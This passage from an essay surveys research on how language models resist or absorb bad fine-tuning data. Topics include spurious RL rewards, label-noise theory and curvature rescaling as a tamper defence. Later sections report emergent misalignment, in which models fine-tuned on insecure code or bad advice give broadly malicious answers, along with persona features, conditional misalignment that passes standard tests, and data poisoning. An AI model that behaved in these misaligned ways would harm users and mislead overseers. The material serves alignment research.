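The view implies that two models with the same score may differ in how easily further training erodes what they have learned. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each model first on general web text, then on a target subject such as music, and finally on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs they also mixed part of the music text into the web text.

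In one experiment with the smaller model size, the researchers continued the music stage until each model stopped improving. The models then had nearly the same loss on music, regardless of how much music text they had seen early. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had consistently lower loss on music. Early exposure also helped retention when every model saw the music text exactly once in total, so the benefit did not come merely from seeing more of it.

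Feng and colleagues found a related pattern in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, when they measured how much it forgot of 50,000 instruction examples after fine-tuning on chemistry. The model forgot examples that were already familiar after pretraining about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, even when the researchers matched the two groups on loss just before the chemistry training. The main result had one exception in the 1-billion-parameter model, where early exposure to an instruction dataset called FLAN did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the new subject, although early exposure to a more modern instruction dataset did.

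These experiments show that a score taken before fine-tuning can miss large differences in retention. They don't show resistance to bad data, because the later training text was ordinary chemistry, music or instructions. Feng and colleagues measured their language models' losses, not their representations, and their explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a two-layer linear network.

In that network, early exposure creates features used only for the target subject. Without early exposure, these features start at zero and stay there during later training, so the network has to learn the subject by changing features that other subjects also use. Training on a new subject then overwrites those changes. The specialised features survive because the new inputs do not vary along them, so their gradient is exactly zero.

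This protection would probably not extend to bad data on the same subject, because wrong answers about music would activate the music features and the gradient would no longer be zero. Proponents of the view usually attribute retention to one coherent encoding that many answers depend on. Under this explanation, a capability could instead last through later training because its features are isolated from the rest of the network, which is nearly the opposite of the unified representations that Kumar and colleagues describe.

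### Random rewards that raise scores

The main counterexample comes from reinforcement learning. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched incorrect labels, and by 29.1 points with correct rewards.

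Qwen often writes its solutions as computer code, although it cannot run the code, and Shao and colleagues trace its gain to this habit. These solutions tend to be more accurate, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% under random and other uninformative rewards. The same rewards often produced no gain in models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Qwen's gain looks like an extreme form of resistance, and a supporter of the view might credit it to an excellent representation of mathematics. Shao and colleagues conclude, however, that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

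Random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training algorithm limits how much an update may change each token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 has bounds of 0.68 and 1.02. With random rewards, a token that falls below its lower bound gets a net push upward, and one that passes its upper bound gets a net push downward. No probability can exceed 1, so this token only gets the upward push. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its bounds, 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets no such advantage.

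Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already memorized the test problems rather than acquired the skill to solve them. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, both rates were zero. Format also explains some of Qwen's improvement, because the standard chat template had lowered its starting score and training largely made up the loss.

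They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and didn't reliably improve with random ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined its performance. Since Qwen was fairly good at arithmetic, they reject the explanation that strong mathematical ability lets a model benefit from random rewards.

The arithmetic experiment is less decisive than it seems, because removing the memorised problems also removed the model's confidence. Clipping strengthens whatever the model is already confident about, whether that confidence comes from memorising an answer or from understanding how to reach it. In the longer arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of around 0.5, so clipping would have had a weak effect even if the model had seen the problems before.

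The dispute is still open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations, and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. Code-style reasoning cannot fully explain the gains, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama also benefited from uninformative rewards on two kinds of task while almost never writing code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internals and attributes the gains to memorisation shortcuts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that even ordinary training with checked rewards changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

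### The reply

Someone who holds the view can point out that random rewards are not quite bad data, because the model trains on its own solutions, many of which may be right. A better reply is that training without useful feedback can only strengthen what is already in the model, so the model's response to it reveals what was there. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about capabilities, not representations.

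They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation, and compared OLMo-2-7B at the end of its main pretraining with the same model after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They trained both on identical solutions with identical random rewards. When the solutions came from the earlier model, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later model gained 4.5. When they came from the later model, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later model gained 13.7. Since both models trained on the same solutions, something about the state of the model itself mattered. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a 2025 paper, can't account for these differences with its proposal that accurate models do better under random rewards because they write fewer wrong solutions that those rewards could reinforce.

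The difference probably did not come from how well the two models encoded arithmetic. With correct rewards, the earlier model improved by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed. Yet random rewards improved it little. The later model had apparently become more likely to use what it had encoded, which is closer to what Burns and colleagues mean by salience than to the accuracy or coherence of a representation.

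The gains were also unstable. At the later stage, a separate set of eight runs with random rewards gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the runs accounted for most of that. Across twelve checkpoints from this phase of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints had an average gain above 10 points. If the gains reflected a well-formed encoding of arithmetic, they would presumably not vary this much between checkpoints.

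Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, with the model merely learning to produce its correct answers more reliably. One of their experiments suggests this. They replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. The training prompts in the successful run contained no mathematics to solve, so the model was probably learning how to respond to such an instruction, using arithmetic it could already do.

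## The view that resistance comes from the data and the optimiser

After training on wrong answers, a model can keep answering correctly for reasons that have little to do with how well it encodes the subject. If most of the labels are right, the model that fits them best will still choose the right answer. If the learning rate is low or the run is short, the weights may not move far enough for the wrong labels to affect its responses. Resistance could therefore appear or disappear with no change in what the model represents.

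### The majority argument

Suppose someone flips 40% of the labels in a very large set of positive and negative reviews, choosing them at random. If a model gives the right label a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6. The best fit therefore gives the right label a probability of 0.6 on every review, so a model with this fit is always right if it answers with the more likely label.

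| Labels flipped | Best-fit probability of the right label | Accuracy when choosing the likelier label | Loss saved, compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 0.693 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 100% | 0.193 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 100% | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.020 |

When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about sentiment, and when more than half are flipped, the best-fitting model gets every review wrong. Any model that fits its data well should therefore drop sharply in accuracy when about half the labels are flipped, however it encodes sentiment.

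The argument assumes unlimited data, so it predicts the general trend better than the result of a single run on 10,000 reviews. At 40% noise, learning sentiment reduces the loss by only 0.020, about 3% of the reduction with clean labels, while memorising every label would reduce it by 0.693. Chance also matters more when the useful signal is this weak. Llama-2 was trained in batches of 16, and flipped labels outnumber correct ones in about one in seven random batches of that size. This may partly explain why Llama-2's accuracy varied so much between seeds.

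With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common label, even if most labels are wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that if wrong labels are spread evenly over c categories, the best classifier tolerates noise up to (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten categories. At 80% noise with ten categories, the right label still appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 8.9%.

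In an older experiment, reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% by chance, but a small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. Because the networks started from scratch, this resistance can't have come from representations that existed before the noisy training.

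Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the updates from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make their networks more resistant. When they replaced the noisy labels with a loss function that simulates an infinitely large batch, accuracy stopped falling as the noise increased. But the cancellation needs enough data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

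### Errors that don't cancel

Having mostly correct labels protects a model much less when errors depend on the input. Suppose 20% of the reviews in a dataset are mixed, and annotators mislabel 70% of those but none of the others. Only 14% of all labels are wrong, yet the best-fitting model gets every mixed review wrong and scores 80% against the correct labels.

Oyen and colleagues tested this kind of noise on small networks that sorted artificial data points into ten categories. The most harmful errors fell far from the true boundaries between categories, where they created false ones. These errors lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

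Consistent errors also change the best fit at a lower error rate than random ones. If all the wrong labels for one category are the same, the tipping point falls to 50%, however many categories there are. It can be lower still for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a message has a 55% chance of belonging to category A and a 45% chance of belonging to B, and annotators relabel 20% of A's messages as B and 20% of B's as C. The probability that the message is labelled A falls to 0.44 (0.8 × 0.55), while the probability that it is labelled B rises to 0.47 (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55), so the best-fitting model predicts B. Random errors spread over many categories would lower both probabilities by about a fifth and leave A ahead. This may be why the plausible, consistent errors in Khan and Misri's experiment did more harm than random ones at the same rate.

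The majority argument implies that a model will learn a single falsehood if that falsehood is the most common answer in the training data. Krestnikov found this in small models trained from scratch. When 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred it in 90%.

Random errors did not displace correct solutions in the same way. When the training data contained four different random errors for every correct solution, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a probability of 36%. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have given it 20%, so label frequencies don't fully explain the result.

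A result from reinforcement learning is harder to explain by correct answers outnumbering wrong ones. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the experimenters replaced some of the correct answers used to set rewards with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but they got worse at graph problems with 50% replaced. Llama learned the wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as the right ones. Good representations don't obviously explain Qwen's resistance either, since Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen model also improved with random rewards.

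### Whose majority?

The majority argument also depends on the model's representations. In a typical dataset each review appears once, with one label, so no individual review has a majority of correct labels. Correct labels are a majority only across reviews that the model treats as similar, and which reviews it treats as similar depends on how it represents them. A model that stored every review separately would learn every wrong label, and the correct labels on similar reviews would not counteract this.

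Rolnick and colleagues' results support this objection. With 100 random labels for each correct one, the convolutional network recognised digits with 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, scored about 40%. The data contained the same weak plurality of correct labels in both cases, but the convolutional network was much better at learning from it.

Still, this explanation requires much less of the model's representations than the view that resistance shows they are well formed. The model has to group reviews by sentiment, which it can learn to do during the noisy training. It doesn't need an accurate world model, or an encoding that many other answers depend on.

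### Slower learning without a different function

The optimiser can make a model resistant even to errors that don't cancel, simply by learning them slowly. How fast gradient descent learns depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½Le², where e is the distance from the minimum and L is the curvature. One step at a learning rate of η multiplies that distance by

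1 − ηL

When the learning rate η is 1/L, the step lands on the minimum. Above 2/L, the step overshoots so far that the error grows and training becomes unstable. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction, so the direction with the highest curvature limits how fast the model can learn in all the others.

Rosati and colleagues point out that someone can increase the curvature without changing anything the model outputs. A network with four weights is enough to show this:

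f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

Suppose all four weights are 1, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with variance 1. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the curvature L of each path near the solution is a² + b² = 2. At a learning rate η of 0.5, 1 − ηL is zero, so either path corrects a small error in about one step.

If a₁ becomes 10 and b₁ becomes 0.1, their product is still 1, so the network computes the same function. But the curvature of path 1 is now 100.01, and a learning rate of 0.5 would multiply its error by about −49 at every step. The rate has to stay below about 0.02, and the best rate for path 1 is about 0.01. At 0.01, the error on path 2 shrinks by only 2% per step, so it takes ln 0.01 / ln 0.98, or about 228 steps, to fall to 1% of its starting value.

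These figures are first-order approximations. The exact update adds η²e²ab to the new error, so in the original network an error of 0.1 falls to 0.0025, not to zero, after one step at a learning rate of 0.5.

Suppose fitting the bad data requires a slightly wrong coefficient for x₂. The original network would reach it almost at once, but after 50 steps the rescaled network would have moved only 64% of the way. Measured in steps, the rescaled network's resistance would appear more than 200 times as great, although path 2 has the same weights and activations in both networks.

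Comparing activations could also mislead. If a₁ and a₂ are the first-layer weights, the CKA between the two networks' hidden activations is 0.71, because path 1's activations are now ten times as large, even though a linear probe could read both inputs perfectly from either network.

Rosati and colleagues apply the same idea to large models, to make openly released ones harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. They split a weight matrix into separate directions, each with its own strength, and multiply the largest strengths by a constant. An added layer then cancels the change. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one point at most. With a large enough multiplier, fine-tuning failed at every learning rate they tested. They also prove that no protection of this kind can guarantee security against a capable attacker.

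Most of the failed runs ended in divergence, which the researchers recorded when a model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled. Those models did not keep their right answers, so the failed runs are not quite examples of resistance as defined here. Resistance of the kind in the four-weight example requires a learning rate low enough to keep training stable.

Most fine-tuning of language models also uses adaptive optimisers, such as AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight. Rosati and colleagues found that with these optimisers, small multipliers can speed up learning at first. The figure of 228 steps therefore doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning, but two models with identical outputs can still learn at different speeds.

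### Learning rate and length of training

Choices as simple as the learning rate also affect how far behaviour changes. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to stop using some of the rules they had learned. At three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the models abandoned the rules at the same pace when training was measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Someone who counted only steps would therefore judge a model trained at a tenth of the learning rate to be ten times as resistant.

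A low learning rate may only delay the damage. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model trained at a rate of 0.00002 still had relatively low perplexity on test answers after ten passes through the data. After twenty passes, its perplexity had risen to 16, about the same as at ten times the rate. Its accuracy was still above 70%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

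The learning rate can affect how much a model forgets, even among runs that learn the new task about equally well. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that runs with similar gains on a new task can differ greatly in how much they forget, depending on the learning rate and batch size. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), Rofin, Varre and Flammarion fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on dialogue data and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

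Rofin and colleagues also measured the angle between the main directions of each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. At the same training loss, higher learning rates rotated these directions more. Their explanation is that rotation grows in proportion to step size, while the reduction in loss grows less than proportionally. They found similar behaviour in a 100-path version of the four-weight network above, where large steps erased features that the new task did not need.

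This complicates the view that resistance comes from the optimiser rather than from the model's representations. A low learning rate seems to preserve a model's behaviour partly by preserving its representations. If so, a resistant model may well have intact representations, but this wouldn't show that they were especially robust before training, because the same model might have lost them at a higher learning rate.

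Differences in settings also affect the comparison of models in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. For the sentiment task, Qwen2 took a fifth as many steps as Llama-2, with batches five times as large and half the learning rate. At 40% noise, Qwen2's accuracy fell to 57.7%, below the 70.0% it had scored before fine-tuning, even though its gentler settings might be expected to protect it. Batch size and learning rate therefore don't explain everything, but because the settings differed, the experiment can't show how much of the gap between the two models came from the models themselves.

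### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Evidence is mixed on whether LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, limits the harm from bad data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that methods such as LoRA were generally more robust to label noise at rates of 20–60%. They attributed this to LoRA being able to change the weights in only a small number of directions, which leaves less capacity for memorising errors. The citing paper's own comparison on GPT-2 found almost no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning at 40% noise.

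Most other comparisons measure forgetting after training on good data, which is only indirect evidence about resistance to bad data. Several suggest that LoRA forgets less mainly because it learns less. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older language model, was trained on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's final accuracy across the tasks was also lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

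*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning and LoRA when the model has learned a similar amount with each. On a set of medical questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 191 new answers with full fine-tuning and forgot 264 old ones. With LoRA, it learned 193 and forgot 286. The model also forgot similar amounts with the two methods on three other sets of questions.

The learning rate may account for much of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces an influential finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less, but only when each method uses the learning rate at which it learns best. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less, and the experimenters could always find a version of it that beat LoRA on both measures. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) is more favourable to LoRA, which forgot less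 than five similar methods in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the exceptions, LoRA forgot the most because the selected learning rate was unusually high.

### Longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model less resistant, whereas it should generally make a model more resistant if resistance came from well-formed representations. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on general benchmarks.

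They then pretrained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Their proposed explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of a simple linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first and weaker ones later. Each new feature improves the network but adds another direction in which a random change to the weights can do harm. Eventually the new features are so weak that, when the weights are perturbed, the added harm outweighs the improvement.

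These results concern ordinary fine-tuning data, and Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The results still show that a model can become more fragile while improving at its original tasks.

Rofin and colleagues trace the fragility to developers lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle in regions of higher curvature. The developers of SmolLM3-3B kept the rate constant for a long time before lowering it. The model's sensitivity to random weight changes stayed flat and then rose sharply when the rate fell, and forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

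If they are right, a detail of the training schedule can make a model much less resistant. But fine-tuning also rotated SmolLM3's activations more after the learning rate fell, so this is not a clean case of resistance changing while representations stay the same. If small weight changes alter a model's outputs a lot, its representations may also lack robustness in the sense of stability under such changes.

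### Are ordinary models different?

Someone who thinks resistance is informative can reply that nobody trains models with weights like 10 and 0.1. Deliberate rescaling shows that, in principle, resistance and representation can vary independently, but they may still be correlated in ordinarily trained models.

The four-weight network supports this reply. Each gradient step multiplies the difference a² − b² on a path by 1 − η²e², so at ordinary learning rates an existing imbalance shrinks slightly. If a path starts with two small weights of similar size, they will stay close in size as they grow. Training would never bring them to 10 and 0.1, where a² − b² is 99.99. Transformers are much more complicated, but such extreme imbalances would be surprising in them too.

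The reply is convincing about deliberate rescaling, but the SmolLM3 results suggest that ordinary models also differ in curvature, and those differences can come from the training schedule. The reply also doesn't address the majority argument, which applies to any model that can learn the task.

Resistance would be more informative if the errors were consistent and made up most of the relevant training data. Most of the data would then support the same falsehood, so errors cancelling out could not explain why a model kept giving the right answer. The researcher would still have to check that the model was not just learning slowly, for example by training for longer and at several learning rates. If it still gave the right answer, the optimiser would be a much less plausible explanation.

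## The view that shared representations spread bad data further

A model with widely shared representations could be less resistant to bad data than one that handles each topic separately, because data that changes a shared feature could affect answers on many topics.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is a weighted sum of two features. The first has strength 2 for any request for advice, and the second has strength 1 for medical questions only. Both weights start at zero, and someone fine-tunes the model on bad medical answers until the sum for medical questions reaches 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's strength, so the weights end at 0.4 and 0.2 (0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1). For a request for advice about money, the sum rises to 0.8 (0.4 × 2), although the training data contained nothing about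 money.

Weights of 0 and 1 would fit the medical data equally well and leave the money question unaffected. But this narrow solution has a total weight change of 1, compared with about 0.45 for the broad one, and gradient descent starting from zero doesn't reach it. If the general feature had a strength of only 0.5, the sum for the money question would rise to 0.2. A strongly encoded feature that helps a model resist scattered errors also helps errors spread when they all push that feature in the same direction.

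### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and others first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

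The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions chosen afterward for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The most misaligned open model, Qwen-Coder-32B, also gave incoherent answers (33%) far more often than misaligned ones (6%).

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced cleaner versions in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. After training on this advice, Qwen-32B gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 18–39% of the time, and over 99% of its answers were coherent. After the sports training, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport. All nine models they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters,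 became misaligned to some degree.

The smallest possible LoRA adapter, in a single layer of a 48-layer model, could also produce the effect. For each token, the adapter computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activations. This made 9.5–21.5% of answers misaligned, depending on the dataset. A change along one direction probably couldn't alter answers on so many subjects unless those answers already depended on something in common.

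### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for that common element in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

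They then compared GPT-4o's activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. To see which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to its activations. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

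The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it raised the model's misalignment score from 0 to 57%, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Activation of the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly because its activation rose in nine of those models, so the separation is less surprising than it sounds. The steering results are better evidence that the feature matters.

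Fine-tuning must have changed more than the toxic persona feature. Steering towards that persona produced no factually incorrect answers on a separate test, while models trained on bad advice gave them more than 80% of the time.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering. Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before any bad fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers to read after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations lay in similar directions across four unrelated subjects.

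When he removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. When he added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something already present, though it comes from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions are responsible only for the spread.

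### The share of bad data

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of subtly wrong answers in a set of 6,000 health questions. With 25% wrong answers, the misalignment score was 5.8%. It rose to 18.2% at half, 30.5% at three quarters and 61.5% when all the answers were wrong. If misalignment were proportional to the share of bad data, the first three figures would be about 15, 31 and 46%, so the correct answers reduced misalignment more than proportionally. The effect was stronger in the coding experiment, where the score was 0.7% with three quarters of the code insecure and 17.7% with all of it insecure.

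However, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still at or close to zero. Someone who tested only the model's answers would have called it resistant, even though its internal state had already moved in the direction that produces misalignment when more of the data is bad.

### Reversal by good data

A feature that can spread the effects of bad training should also be able to spread those of good training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

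Other work suggests that recovery can be less complete. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

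Retraining may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models can pass standard tests after further training on helpful and harmless data, but still give broadly misaligned answers when a prompt contains certain cues. Mixing good data into the original training set had the same result. The quick reversal is therefore evidence that good data can suppress the behaviour, but not that it restores the model to its earlier state.

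### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

The same kind of spread occurs with harmless data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it gave birds 19th-century names that are no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century on topics other than birds. It said the United States has 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

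Betley and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms:

P(behaviour | data) ∝ P(data | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

Suppose a modern assistant would use an outdated bird name one time in 100, and a 19th-century speaker would use it half the time. Each training example then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by 50. But a model that always behaves like a 19th-century speaker would give the same bird names as one that does so only when asked about birds, so the data don't favour either. Which one the model becomes depends on the last term, which represents how easy each behaviour is for the model to learn.

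They suggest that the broad behaviour has the advantage because GPT-4.1's pretraining data included many 19th-century speakers, and probably none who were modern on every subject except birds. On this account, the spread requires good representations. If a model didn't encode the connection between old bird names and their period, training on those names wouldn't lead it to mention the telegraph.

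Soligo, Turner and others argued in a 2026 ICLR paper that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that in related experiments with malicious medical advice, narrow solutions needed larger weights to reach the same training performance, which agrees with the two-feature calculation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards other solutions by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and was less misaligned elsewhere.

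The timing fits the calculation less well. In the calculation, the effect on other questions grows as the model learns the task, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code had typically learned 93% of the task before measurable misalignment appeared. The shared feature might have been changing earlier without affecting the answers, as it did at low shares of bad data, but they didn't measure activations. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after models had learned about 39% of the task.

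### The limits of sharing

Soligo and others argued in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which subtracts average activations to obtain a misalignment direction for each model. The directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing such a direction from the activations can reduce misalignment.

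Li and colleagues found that this convergence depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. They tried to repair the model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. When they kept the content of datasets but changed the format, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by about half on average.

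They could also predict where misalignment would spread. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which inflates the average, but the pattern held across many layers. The two-feature calculation leads to the same prediction, because a question that activates more of the trained features moves further.

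These results count against the idea that models have a single switch between good and evil. When Li and colleagues simply instructed models to act evil, distance from the training data was not consistently related to how harmful the answers were. A shared representation also doesn't guarantee that everything spreads, since Park's geography networks could fail to carry new facts from one task to another.

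The prediction from activations is the most direct support for the view that representations determine how far the effects of bad data spread, but it is based on comparing prompts within one model. To show that better representations make a model less resistant, researchers would have to compare different models, and they have usually used model size as a proxy for better representations.

### Do larger models misalign more readily?

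On this view, larger models infer more from the same data. A small model trained on insecure code may learn only to write insecure code, while a large one may also learn what kind of author would write it without warning the user.

Some evidence supports this view. Wang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of pretraining compute. Among models large enough to answer coherently, misalignment generally rose with size. The researchers attribute this to larger models needing less data to generalise. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, although the Gemma-2 family probably showed the reverse.

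Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and GPT-4o. The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on medical advice. Only two open models became misaligned with both random seeds after training on code, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. However, the researchers set the learning rate separately for each model, and cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment while keeping nearly all of its performance on the coding task. Differences in learning rate could therefore account for some of the correlation with size.

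Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used the same learning rate for eight open models and trained each on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on topics outside the training data and calculated how far each rate had moved towards its maximum:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
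|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 |
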